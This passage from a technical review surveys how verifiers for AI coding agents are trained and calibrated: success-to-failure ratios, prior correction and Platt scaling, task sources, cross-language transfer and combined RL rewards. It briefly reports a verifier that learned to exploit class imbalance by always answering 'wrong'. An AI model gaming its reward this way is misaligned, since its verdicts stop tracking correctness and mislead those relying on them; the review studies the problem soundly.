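For unfamiliar scaffolds, the closest evidence is a test by Zeng and colleagues of four earlier verifiers. The attempts came from several models, half of them working in SWE-agent and half in OpenHands:

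| Verifier | AUC, SWE-bench Verified (500 attempts) | AUC, several languages (276 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| R2E-Gym | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| OpenHands critic | 0.486 | 0.522 |
| DeepSWE | 0.667 | 0.629 |

On the attempts that Shum and colleagues collected in OpenHands, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC had been between 0.718 and 0.776, and DeepSWE's had been between 0.732 and 0.758. The drop from these values is much larger than the standard error, which is about 0.025 for 500 attempts. On the multilingual set, only DeepSWE's verifier was clearly better than chance.

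The scaffold is only one possible cause, because the models also differed and Zeng and colleagues do not report separate results for SWE-agent and OpenHands. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on attempts in both scaffolds but evaluated it only in OpenHands. Hu and Chong trained and tested SWE-Critix on attempts by a single model in a single scaffold and left other combinations to future work.

None of these studies tests a verifier on a new scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. They also don't train verifiers for repository repair on agents of increasing strength and test each one on agents stronger than those it was trained on.

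### Why on-policy data goes out of date

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy with every update, so attempts from the start of a run gradually become off-policy. The agent stops making some mistakes, starts making others and succeeds more often.

A change in the agent's success rate is enough to miscalibrate the verifier's scores. If the rate rises from 20% to 40% and the agent's successes and failures each look the same as before, an attempt that should have scored 0.5 before should now score 0.73. Correcting the scores for the new success rate does not teach the verifier to recognise new kinds of mistake.

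Refreshing a verifier means collecting attempts from the current version of the agent, running tests to label them, and training the verifier on them, usually together with older data. Researchers then need to check its AUC and calibration on new attempts that weren't used for training. The training data should have the same ratio of successes to failures for each version of the agent. Otherwise, the verifier can learn to reward the style of later versions, because they succeed more often.

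Generating the attempts takes most of the time. Shum and colleagues trained a verifier on 100,000 examples in about 20 hours on four GPU servers. Zeng and colleagues' agent took about 38 minutes per attempt, so 20,000 new attempts would take nearly 13,000 hours of agent time, although many can run at once. Reinforcement learning that uses tests as the reward already produces labelled attempts. Verifiers are most useful for tasks without tests, but they are also hardest to update there because new attempts are harder to label.

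Some methods avoid training a separate verifier on old attempts. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the current policy compares its own attempts, so the judge changes along with the agent. The policy ranks attempts only against others with the same test result, so it cannot place a failure above a success. LatentSift's filter relies on internal states from the policy's own training attempts, though some of those attempts may come from earlier versions of the policy.

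### Training the agent and verifier together

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) updates the verifier, called the critic, throughout the agent's training. It is a different system from ExecCritic, which writes tests. Two small sets of added weights turn one frozen Qwen3-8B model into a coder and a critic. The coder writes eight solutions to a problem, and tests label them. The critic learns from those labels, and then the coder learns from both the test results and the critic's scores. The critic has more influence when its scores agree more closely with the tests on those eight solutions, so a critic that is often wrong early in training does less damage.

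When Cao and He trained the critic and the coder jointly, the score on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite was 18.3%, compared with 15.9% when they trained the critic first and the coder afterwards. The difference is seven tasks, which could be chance. The average over six sets of shorter programming problems was also higher with joint training, at 48.3% compared with 46.2%.

The jointly trained critic had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.061, compared with 0.124 for a critic trained separately while the coder stayed at its starting point. This is consistent with up-to-date training data improving calibration. But the two critics also differed in how they were trained, so fresher data may not explain all of the improvement.

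*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) offers some evidence that a verifier need not be matched so closely to its agent. Its verifier writes test code to judge repairs. The trained verifier raised the original repair model's resolve rate from 31.9% to 36.5%. It helped the trained repair model about as much (estimated difference −0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.6 to 2.4), so any extra benefit from pairing the two trained models is unlikely to exceed about 2.4 points. This may not hold for verifiers that read trajectories, because their judgments, unlike test results, can depend on how the agent writes about its work.

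Joint training also requires tests for every training problem. If the coder continues to change after joint training ends, the critic will go out of date like any other. Cao and He list keeping it calibrated as future work.

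## The ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data

An agent's success rate determines the ratio of successes to failures that researchers collect, but they can change it by leaving some attempts out. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of each, while Shum and colleagues settled on two successes for every failure in SWE-RM. Zeng and colleagues cite SWE-RM for their limit of four failures per success, although SWE-RM recommends far fewer failures than that limit allows.

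### Five ratios with the same amount of data

Shum and colleagues kept the number of training trajectories fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. The resulting verifiers then scored 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified by each of two agents:

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
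| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The paper concludes that a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed attempts generally works best. The calibration results strongly support this. For Max, the average gap between scores and success rates grows from 12 percentage points at 2:1 to 54 at 1:8.

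The ranking of attempts changes much less. The 2:1 verifier has the highest AUC for both agents, but its leads of 0.013 to 0.027 are about one or two standard errors. No ratio is clearly best for selecting attempts. For Max, 1:4 beats the recommended ratio by four tasks, and its average over the two agents is slightly higher, at 66.7% versus 66.5%.

The best ratio could also lie outside the range tested, because Shum and colleagues had too few successful attempts to go beyond 2:1. The total number of attempts was fixed, so the 2:1 set contained six times as many successes as the 1:8 set. The 2:1 set's small lead in AUC may come from those extra successes.

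Researchers more often have a fixed number of successes and must decide how many failures to add. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied a similar problem with 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They argue that researchers could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful records with little loss. When comparing the averages of two groups, the standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of 1/successes + 1/failures, so with 1,000 successes, going from 1,000 failures to 8,000 reduces it by only 25%. A verifier might gain more than this from extra failures, because code can go wrong in many ways, but the SWE-RM experiment did not test this.

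### Why the ratio should shift scores without reordering them

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed attempts means odds of 2 and a probability of 0.67. Suppose a certain kind of attempt is L times as common among successes as among failures. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an attempt of that kind succeeded are the overall odds times L.

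A verifier trained at overall odds t learns to report t × L. If it then judges an agent whose overall odds are d, the true odds are d × L. Therefore:

`true odds = reported odds × d / t`

Suppose the training data had one success for every eight failures, and the agent succeeds twice for every failure. Then d/t is 2 ÷ 1/8 = 16. An attempt that gives no evidence either way has L = 1, so it scores 0.11 even though its chance of success is 67%. An attempt that scores 0.5 has a 94% chance of success.

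Multiplying all the odds by 16 leaves the attempts in the same order, so neither AUC nor Best@32 changes. In practice, the ratio can affect the ranking a little, because a verifier trained on few successes learns less about what they look like.

### How well the derivation fits the results

If the ratio were the only source of error, all scores would be too low or all too high. The ECE would then equal the difference between the agent's success rate and the verifier's average score. This difference is largest for a verifier that cannot tell attempts apart, because it gives every attempt the success rate from training. The ratio alone can therefore cause an ECE of at most:

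`|agent's success rate − share of successes in training|`

Flash resolves 51.6% of tasks and Max 67.0%, which gives these limits:

| Ratio | Successes in training | Limit, Flash | Measured ECE, Flash | Limit, Max | Measured ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.18 | 0.235 | 0.34 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.185 | 0.47 | 0.299 |
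| 1:8 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.349 | 0.56 | 0.541 |

The fit is good at a ratio of 1:8. A verifier with some skill should have an ECE slightly below the limit. If the log odds for correct and wrong attempts form two bell curves, separated just enough to produce the measured AUCs, the ECE should be about 0.35 for Flash and 0.51 for Max.

The rest of the table fits less well. About half of Flash's attempts are correct, so its scores should be best calibrated near 1:1, but they were best calibrated at 2:1. The ratio can explain at most 0.02 of Flash's error of 0.132 at 1:1, and almost none of Max's 0.121 at 2:1. Something else must be adding to the error. The verifiers may be overconfident, with scores too close to 0 and 1. The training attempts may also differ from the benchmark's in more than their success rate, partly because Shum and colleagues dropped every task that no attempt solved. ECE does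 not show whether scores are too high or too low, so these figures cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

ECE also does not rise steadily as failures are added. It is higher at 1:2 than at 1:4 for both agents, which base rates cannot explain. The same verifiers probably judged both agents, so a single unlucky training run at 1:2 could have caused both reversals.

These results also help explain the difference between verifiers A and B, which made equally good selections but had very different effects in reinforcement learning. A's training ratio was 2:1 and B's was 1:4, and A's ECE was about a third of B's. Changing only the ratio from 1:4 to 2:1 cuts ECE for Max from 0.299 to 0.121, so the ratio could account for most of the difference in ECE. But the same change raises AUC by only 0.013, and the AUCs of A and B differ by 0.095. The rest of that gap probably came from other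 differences in their training data.

### Correcting scores after training

No single ratio can suit every agent. A verifier trained on successful and failed attempts at 2:1 has about the right base rate for Max but will overrate an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. The alternative is to keep the training data unchanged and adjust the verifier's scores.

Prior correction applies the formula above. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives it for any number of classes. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. Their agent resolved 20.6% of tasks, so a score of 0.77 should become 0.46.

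When the new success rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They take the average score as a first estimate, use it to correct every score, and average the corrected scores to get the next estimate. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing. Suppose a verifier trained at 1:1 gives 0.8 to four fifths of correct attempts and one fifth of wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. If it judges an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the successive estimates are 39%, 32% and 28%, eventually reaching 20%. The scores of 0.8 and 0.2 then become 0.5 and 0.06, which are the true success rates of the attempts that received each score.

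Saerens and colleagues tried this with a small neural network trained on artificial data split equally between two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Using this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share.

Two other methods fit a correction to attempts with known outcomes. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes both. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the log odds of the scores, which learns a multiplier and a constant. Temperature scaling learns only the multiplier. With z as the log odds of the original score, the methods compare as follows:

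| Method | Corrected log odds | Needs labelled attempts | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | z + ln(d/t) | Only to measure the success rate directly | A changed success rate |
| Temperature scaling | z / T | Yes | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | Yes | Both |

Temperature scaling cannot correct the error from a 1:8 training ratio, because it can move a score of 0.11 towards 0.5 but not past it, and the correct value in the example was 0.67. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), one set of results for CodeLlama-70b had an ECE of 0.18 after temperature scaling and 0.04 after Platt scaling. In another set, temperature scaling did slightly better, at 0.02 compared with 0.05, so Platt scaling's added constant is not always needed. *On the calibration of Just-in-time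 Defect Prediction* (2025) found that Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.12 to 0.04 for a model that predicts which code changes introduce bugs, and that temperature scaling helped less.

All three methods keep the scores in the same order if the multiplier is positive. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), ECE was low after Platt scaling only because nearly all the predictions had moved close to the base rate.

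Prior correction is exact only if successes and failures each have the same distribution in training as in use. Leaving out failures at random preserves these distributions, but other ways of balancing data do not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on data balanced with SMOTE, which creates new examples of the rarer class by blending existing ones. The correction left AUC at 0.863 and slightly worsened ECE, from 0.090 to 0.096.

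According to *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), Platt scaling may be appropriate when part of one class has been left out of the training data, if it could have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, the paper recommends fitting a flexible curve instead of Platt scaling's straight line.

A correction needs fairly few labels. A 50% success rate estimated from 100 attempts at different tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. *E-valuator* (2025), which learns from labelled attempts when to reject an agent's work, found that results were noisier with 100 mathematics attempts than with larger sets, but that set size otherwise had little effect.

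None of the studies of trained verifiers for repository repair compares prior correction with changing the training ratio. The closest result is from Kaddour and colleagues, who fitted a logistic curve to the estimates of an untrained judge, GPT-5.2-Codex. The comparison would take little compute with SWE-RM's five ratios, because prior correction adds one constant to log odds that Shum and colleagues have already computed. If the correction lowered the 1:8 verifier's ECE to about that of the 2:1 verifier, there would be little reason to discard failed attempts to improve calibration.

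### Verdicts without scores

The ratio matters more for a verifier that writes an analysis and ends with only YES or NO, because there is no score to correct afterwards. If such a verifier learns to give the more probable answer, it outputs YES when t × L is above 1, where t is the ratio of successes to failures in the training data and L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the attempt succeeded than if it failed. After training with three failures per success, L must be above 3 for the verifier to output YES, compared with above 1 after training on equal numbers.

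Reinforcement learning can make this worse by rewarding a verifier for giving the more common verdict regardless of the evidence. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), about 75% of the training examples for a mathematics verifier were wrong solutions, so it could usually be right by always answering "wrong". The verifier learned to exploit this imbalance, and training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions solved the problem. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) balanced its training data for scientific answers to prevent the same problem.

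Hu and Chong also used equal numbers of successful and failed attempts in reinforcement learning for SWE-Critix, whose base model had almost always output YES. They have not yet tried ratios of 2:1, 1:2 or 4:1. Equal numbers may not give the highest accuracy on their test set, where 66% of attempts passed, because a verifier should require less evidence to output YES when most attempts are correct.

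### Limiting the successes from each task

A verifier can learn different things from two training sets with the same ratio of successes to failures if the successes come from different tasks. When an agent attempts every task many times, easy tasks supply most of the successes. Pan and colleagues collected 172 successes from a 7-billion-parameter agent in the MoatlessTools scaffold. Their counts under different caps on successes per task show that the 172 came from 36 tasks, and that 20 of those tasks supplied 150 of the successes.

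If most successes come from easy tasks and most failures from hard ones, a verifier can predict success from the kind of task, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same task. Pan and colleagues therefore allowed at most two successes per task when they trained verifiers for MoatlessTools, and sampled an equal number of failures. They did not train a verifier without the cap for comparison.

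They did vary the cap when fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Maximum successes per task | Training attempts | Resolved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| No cap | 172 | 9.3% |

The best and worst results differ by six of 300 tasks, so the experiment does not show that two is the right number. But it suggests that the extra 110 successes from easy tasks did little to improve the agent.

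When fine-tuning the agent, Pan and colleagues kept the successes with the fewest steps. Selecting a verifier's training data this way could teach it to reward brevity, because only the successes would be unusually short. King and Zeng warn of this kind of error with the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population, so the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care.

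Even with a cap on successes, hard tasks can still supply most of the failures. When fine-tuning SWE-Critix, Hu and Chong used one success and one failure from each issue, so that knowing the issue doesn't help predict the label. For reinforcement learning, they kept every remaining failure and drew successes from each issue in turn until the totals matched. This covers as many issues as possible, but an issue with many failures can still contribute more failures than successes.

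Training a verifier on pairs of successful and failed attempts makes its scores less comparable across tasks. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier scores an attempt at each that gives no evidence of whether it succeeded. It will score both 0.5, when the correct scores are 0.9 and 0.1. No single correction can fix both, because the odds have to be multiplied by 9 for the first task and divided by 9 for the second. This doesn't affect choosing among attempts at the same task, but it makes a fixed threshold for accepting patches less reliable.

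### Failures that look like successes

Some failures, such as empty patches, are easy to recognise. Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent submitted an empty patch in 13.8% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, which accounted for about 17% of its failures. A verifier that recognised only these and guessed about everything else would have an AUC of about 0.59. Xu and colleagues removed empty patches from R4P's test data for this reason, along with patches that changed only comments or tests.

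Hard negatives are failures that closely resemble successes, such as a patch that fixes the reported case but misses a related one. A verifier should learn more from them than from other failures, because they are the ones it is most likely to choose by mistake. Hu and Chong used a mild form of hard negatives by taking failures from the same issues as the successes. Yet even after reinforcement learning, SWE-Critix recognised only 64% of failures, compared with 85% of successes. Hu and Chong suggest this is because failures are more varied and their signs are sometimes subtle.

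A training method that improves a verifier's rankings overall does not necessarily help it judge nearly correct solutions. *Aletheia* (2026) compared code verifiers trained only on their own correct responses with verifiers also trained on their own wrong ones. Including the wrong responses generally improved rankings, with larger gains for larger models. But on the paper's hard test set, both kinds of verifier did about equally well, and both ranked nearly correct solutions poorly.

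Some data filters unintentionally remove hard negatives. Zeng and colleagues kept a training example for Dockerless only if GLM-5, the model that produced the reasoning, reached the same verdict as the tests. The filter prevents the verifier from learning bad reasoning, but it also discards failures that GLM-5 consistently mistook for successes.

Deliberately collecting hard negatives can increase the share of wrong labels, because an attempt that looks correct but fails its tests may really be correct. Suppose 10% of the attempts labelled as failures are correct patches that unfair tests rejected. A researcher selects the failures that an existing verifier scores highly, which include 60% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the selected "failures" are correct, four times the original share. In a collection like SWE-Gym, where more than half of the audited tasks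 had a test that rejects reasonable fixes, researchers would need to check the tests before training on such examples.

None of these studies compares a verifier for repository repair trained on random failures with one trained on the same number of hard failures, so the argument for hard negatives in this setting is based on reasoning.

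## Task sources and the amount of training data

Shum and colleagues kept the total number of training attempts fixed when they varied the ratio of successes to failures. In another experiment, they varied the total from 500 to about 100,000, sampling evenly from their agents and task collections.

Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally selected better solutions as the number of candidates per task rose towards 32, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 selected worse ones. Selection improved a lot up to about 25,000 training attempts and only slightly from there to 100,000. The scores kept improving over that range, with a wider gap between correct and wrong attempts. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 training attempts, about seven times its value with 100,000.

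Agents seem to need less data than this. Jain and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter agent improved little when trained on more than about 800 successful attempts, although a 32-billion-parameter agent was still improving at 3,200. One likely reason is that an agent learns from every thought and action in an attempt, while SWE-RM's loss covers only the one-word answer at the end.

Verifiers trained on the smallest sets also received few weight updates. Shum and colleagues report a batch size of 128 and a single pass through the data. If they used these settings throughout, training took four updates with 500 examples, 39 with 5,000, and about 780 with 100,000. After four updates, a verifier is still close to its base model. An ECE of 0.481 is almost exactly what a verifier would get by scoring all of Flash's attempts 1, and SWE-Critix's base model, from the same family, answered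 YES nearly every time. Training for several passes over the small sets would show how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from longer training.

### Why more candidates can make selection worse

If a verifier's scores were unrelated to correctness, its selections would be random, and so equally good with four candidates or 32. If results fall as candidates are added, the verifier's very highest scores must be less reliable than its merely high ones. Shum and colleagues think this happens when a candidate is unlike anything in the training data. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them will be like this, and a single wrong candidate with a mistakenly high score is enough to fail the task.

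Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and the verifier ranks its attempts perfectly except that 3% of the wrong ones score above every correct one. Each attempt then has a 1.5% chance of being such a mistake, and with *k* independent attempts:

`chance of a correct pick = 0.985^k − 0.485^k`

The first term is the chance that the attempts include no such mistakes, and the second removes the cases where they also include no correct attempt.

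| Attempts | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 32 | 62% |

The first few extra attempts help because they make it more likely that at least one is correct. Later attempts mostly add chances for the verifier to select an incorrect one. The verifier's within-task AUC is 0.97 regardless of the number of attempts.

The figure of 5,000 is not a general minimum. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on 2,636 attempts, and its selections still improved when the number of candidates rose from eight to 16. But the training data included attempts by the agent it was judging. The verifier selected poorly among attempts by the newer Qwen3-Coder agents, which is consistent with the explanation that verifiers judge unfamiliar attempts less accurately, although its short context window also contributed.

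### Seven combinations of sources

Shum and colleagues also trained verifiers on three of the task collections, separately and in every combination:

| Training source | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | Best@32, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.076 | 61.2% | 0.774 | 0.048 | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.033 | 58.4% | 0.736 | 0.039 | 70.0% |
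| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.087 | 58.8% | 0.742 | 0.044 | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.034 | 60.2% | 0.772 | 0.035 | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.087 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.039 | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.138 | 59.6% | 0.765 | 0.107 | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.067 | 61.2% | 0.766 | 0.033 | 71.8% |

The verifier trained on SWE-rebench alone had the highest AUC for both agents. It led the verifiers trained on each other single source by 0.032 to 0.038, which is at least two standard errors, so the difference is probably real. Shum and colleagues suggest that SWE-rebench has the best data. The selection results are less clear because the largest gap between any two verifiers is 14 tasks for Flash and 10 for Max.

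They chose a mixture drawn mainly from SWE-rebench, with some SWE-smith and SWE-Gym data, to balance quality, calibration and scale. The table only weakly supports this choice. Compared with SWE-rebench alone, the three-way mixture resolved the same number of tasks for each agent, had a slightly lower AUC, and was slightly better calibrated. Its only outright best result was ECE for Max. The table supports using only SWE-Gym and SWE-smith at least as well, since that pair came within 0.002 of the best AUC for both agents and had an ECE of about 0.035 for each.

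Mixing did not reliably improve calibration either. Adding SWE-smith to SWE-rebench raised ECE from 0.076 to 0.138 for Flash and from 0.048 to 0.107 for Max, although SWE-smith alone had low ECE. Adding SWE-Gym as well lowered it again. One poor training run could explain this, as it could the odd result at a ratio of 1:2. Or the ratio of successes to failures may have differed between the collections, so that recognising a task's collection helped to predict the label. Shum and colleagues do not say whether they kept the ratio the same in each.

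The paper does not give the size of each training set, either here or in its comparison of on-policy and off-policy data. A better argument for mixing task sources is that one small collection cannot supply 100,000 varied attempts. To reach that number, each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks would have to supply about 41 attempts.

The final SWE-RM differs from every verifier in the table. Shum and colleagues list R2E-Gym among its training sources, but they did not include R2E-Gym in this comparison. The solutions SWE-RM selected for Max resolved 74.6% of tasks, 14 tasks more than those selected by the verifier trained on the three-way mixture. For Flash, however, SWE-RM had a lower AUC than that verifier, 0.783 compared with 0.807.

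### Real and injected bugs

SWE-rebench and SWE-Gym contain bugs that developers reported and fixed, while most of SWE-smith's bugs are injected. Two thirds of SWE-smith's tasks come from the two methods that make the smallest changes. One asks a language model to introduce an error into a function (a median change of three lines), and the other alters the code mechanically (five lines). These bugs probably give a verifier fewer examples of plausible but incomplete fixes than real bugs do, because a fix such as restoring a deleted condition either works or does not.

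Injected bugs may have fairer tests, however. When the bug is a damaged function, the tests that detect it existed before the bug and check behaviour that used to work, so they cannot require a function name that a developer invented while writing the fix, as the Pylint test did. But the issue text may not mention everything that the tests check. Yang and colleagues gave the model that writes it the code change, the test output and the source of one failing test chosen at random, while tasks that combine several bugs have a median of 15 failing tests.

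Yang and colleagues measured how much these differences matter for training agents. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 507 successful attempts at each type of task and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Type of bug | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Undone pull request | 9.2% |
| Function rewritten by a model | 8.8% |
| Mechanical change | 8.6% |
| Error introduced by a model on request | 5.7% |

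Each figure has a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the last type clearly differs from the others. That type is the most common in SWE-smith. In a separate test, model-written issues gave 7.7% and original issues gave 7.8%. Both experiments used only successful attempts, so they do not show which tasks produce the most informative failures for a verifier.

SWE-rebench's advantage is unlikely to come from careful checking, because its pipeline is fully automatic. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each task's tests are fair and whether its issue is clear. On 413 held-out examples, its predictions about the tests were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Its predictions about the issues were correct 79% of the time, slightly less often than always giving the more common answer. Filtering by these predictions would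 therefore not reliably remove faulty tasks.

Variety is a more likely advantage of SWE-rebench, which averages about six tasks per repository, compared with more than 200 in SWE-Gym and nearly 400 in SWE-smith. SWE-rebench tasks also resemble SWE-bench tasks, since both come from real issues and the pull requests that resolved them. The ablation cannot separate these explanations.

### From ten repositories to thousands

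Shum and colleagues compare their training data with that of earlier verifiers:

| Verifier | Training attempts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,636 | 11 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 10 |
| OpenHands critic (2025) | Not disclosed | 11 |
| DeepSWE | Not disclosed | 10 |
| SWE-RM | About 100,000 | About 170 |

Two of these figures are doubtful. Jain and colleagues give 3,321 as the number of successful attempts used to train their agent, but a verifier also needs failed attempts. The figure of 170 repositories is hard to reconcile with a mixture drawn mainly from SWE-rebench, which covers 3,468 repositories. It may come from a separate benchmark that Badertdinov and colleagues also built, which has 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

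The number of repositories does not explain most of SWE-RM's advantage over the SWE-Gym verifier. Shum and colleagues also trained a verifier on SWE-Gym alone, with the same 11 repositories. Selecting attempts with this verifier gave a higher resolve rate than selecting with the original SWE-Gym verifier, by 7.6 points for Flash and 6.0 points for Max, although the two had the same AUC for Flash. These gains in selection must come mainly from other changes, such as the newer base model, the longer context window, and the number and source of the attempts.

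### New issues or new repositories

A verifier's test results also depend on how researchers separate its training data from its test data. Hu and Chong randomly held out a fifth of their issues for testing. The full set has about 51,000 issues from 1,655 repositories, or roughly 31 per repository. SWE-Critix had therefore probably trained on other issues from nearly every project in its test set, so its 78% accuracy applies to new issues in familiar projects.

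Holding out whole repositories is a harder test than splitting the data at random, though how much harder is unknown for verifiers. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) compared the two splits for models that repair security flaws. With whole repositories held out, exact matches to the developers' fix were 88% to 90% lower than with a random split, and a less strict measure of similarity was 21% to 30% lower. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting on each project's wording and patterns. A verifier would probably lose less, because it only has to recognise a correct fix, not reproduce one.

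Splits within a repository can leak information too. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a model predicted how soon lines of code would be removed. Its concordance, a ranking measure similar to AUC, was 0.83 when the lines were split by file, about 0.75 when they were split by the commit that added them, and 0.72 when the model was tested on later code. Lines added together tend to be deleted together, so a split by file puts closely related lines in both the training and test sets. Attempts at the same issue are related in a similar way, so they should at least never be divided between a verifier's training and test sets.

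The right train-test split depends on how the verifier will be used. A company that trains one on its own project's past issues needs to test it on later issues from that project, while a verifier released for general use needs testing on projects outside its training data. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends splitting by repository, by time and by the system that generated the patches, and stating the assumptions behind each split.

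SWE-bench Verified tests a model on new repositories only if the training data excludes the benchmark's 12 projects. Yang and colleagues left them out of SWE-smith. Badertdinov and colleagues do not list such an exclusion among their selection criteria for SWE-rebench. If Shum and colleagues trained on tasks from those projects, familiarity with them could explain some of SWE-rebench's lead in the ablation.

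### Languages other than Python

All four collections consist of Python projects. Zeng and colleagues found that most trained verifiers did worse on a benchmark in other languages than on SWE-bench Verified. Python-only training is not the whole reason, because four general models with no verifier training also did worse, even though they could see the developers' fix. GPT-5.4's AUC fell from 75.9% to 59.5%, and the other three fell by between 7 and 11 points. Dockerless fell by 9 points despite training on several languages. The attempts in the second benchmark may be harder to judge.

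Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, isolated the effect of language by training four versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 comparisons each. Every comparison was between a better and a worse version of some code, judged on correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model preferred the better version:

| Training languages | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C++ |
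|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Widely used languages | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| Java only | 81.4% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 75.4% | 79.6% |
| Python only | 86.0% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 69.8% |

The model trained on all the languages scored less than one point lower on Python than the Python-only model, and 14 to 15 points higher on Java, Go and C++. The Python-only model did well on JavaScript, which like Python does not require programmers to declare types, and badly on the languages that do. Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all four models, but the Python-only model's scores differ by more than 16 points between languages.

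A result on short programming problems looks more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler to choose among eight solutions in each of five languages, which raised scores over a single attempt by 1.2 points in JavaScript, 3.6 in Go, 4.1 in Python, 5.2 in C++ and 8.0 in Java. They argue that a correct algorithm has the same structure in any language. This argument applies less to repository repair, where a patch must also fit the project's build system, type declarations and libraries.

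Much broader training data is now available. *MEnvAgent* (2026) has 3,005 tasks from 942 repositories in ten languages, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) has 807,693 multilingual tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. One attempt at each SWE-Universe task would produce about eight times as many attempts as SWE-RM was trained on, from roughly 300 times as many repositories.

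## Using the verifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning

When a verifier's score is the reward in reinforcement learning, a high score for a wrong attempt makes the agent more likely to make the same kind of wrong attempt again. The same mistake affects at most one task when the verifier is only choosing among finished attempts.

### How rewards become updates

GRPO and similar methods judge each attempt against a group of attempts at the same task. They convert its reward into an advantage:

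`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it for attempts with negative advantages. Larger advantages cause larger changes. The update leaves out tool output, because the agent didn't write it.

Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If one of 16 attempts passes, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

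Often, all of an agent's attempts at a task get the same reward, and the agent learns nothing from that group of attempts. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on repository repairs with test rewards, and 34.3% of the groups had identical outcomes.

### SWE-RM's combined reward

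A verifier's score can separate attempts that have the same test result. Shum and colleagues therefore added SWE-RM's score to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Issue resolved | 1 + score |
| Finished, but not resolved | 0 + score |
| Unfinished | −0.5 + score |

Here is how this works for a group of four attempts:

| Attempt | Outcome | Score | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage with tests only |
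|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resolved | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| B | Wrong patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.58 |
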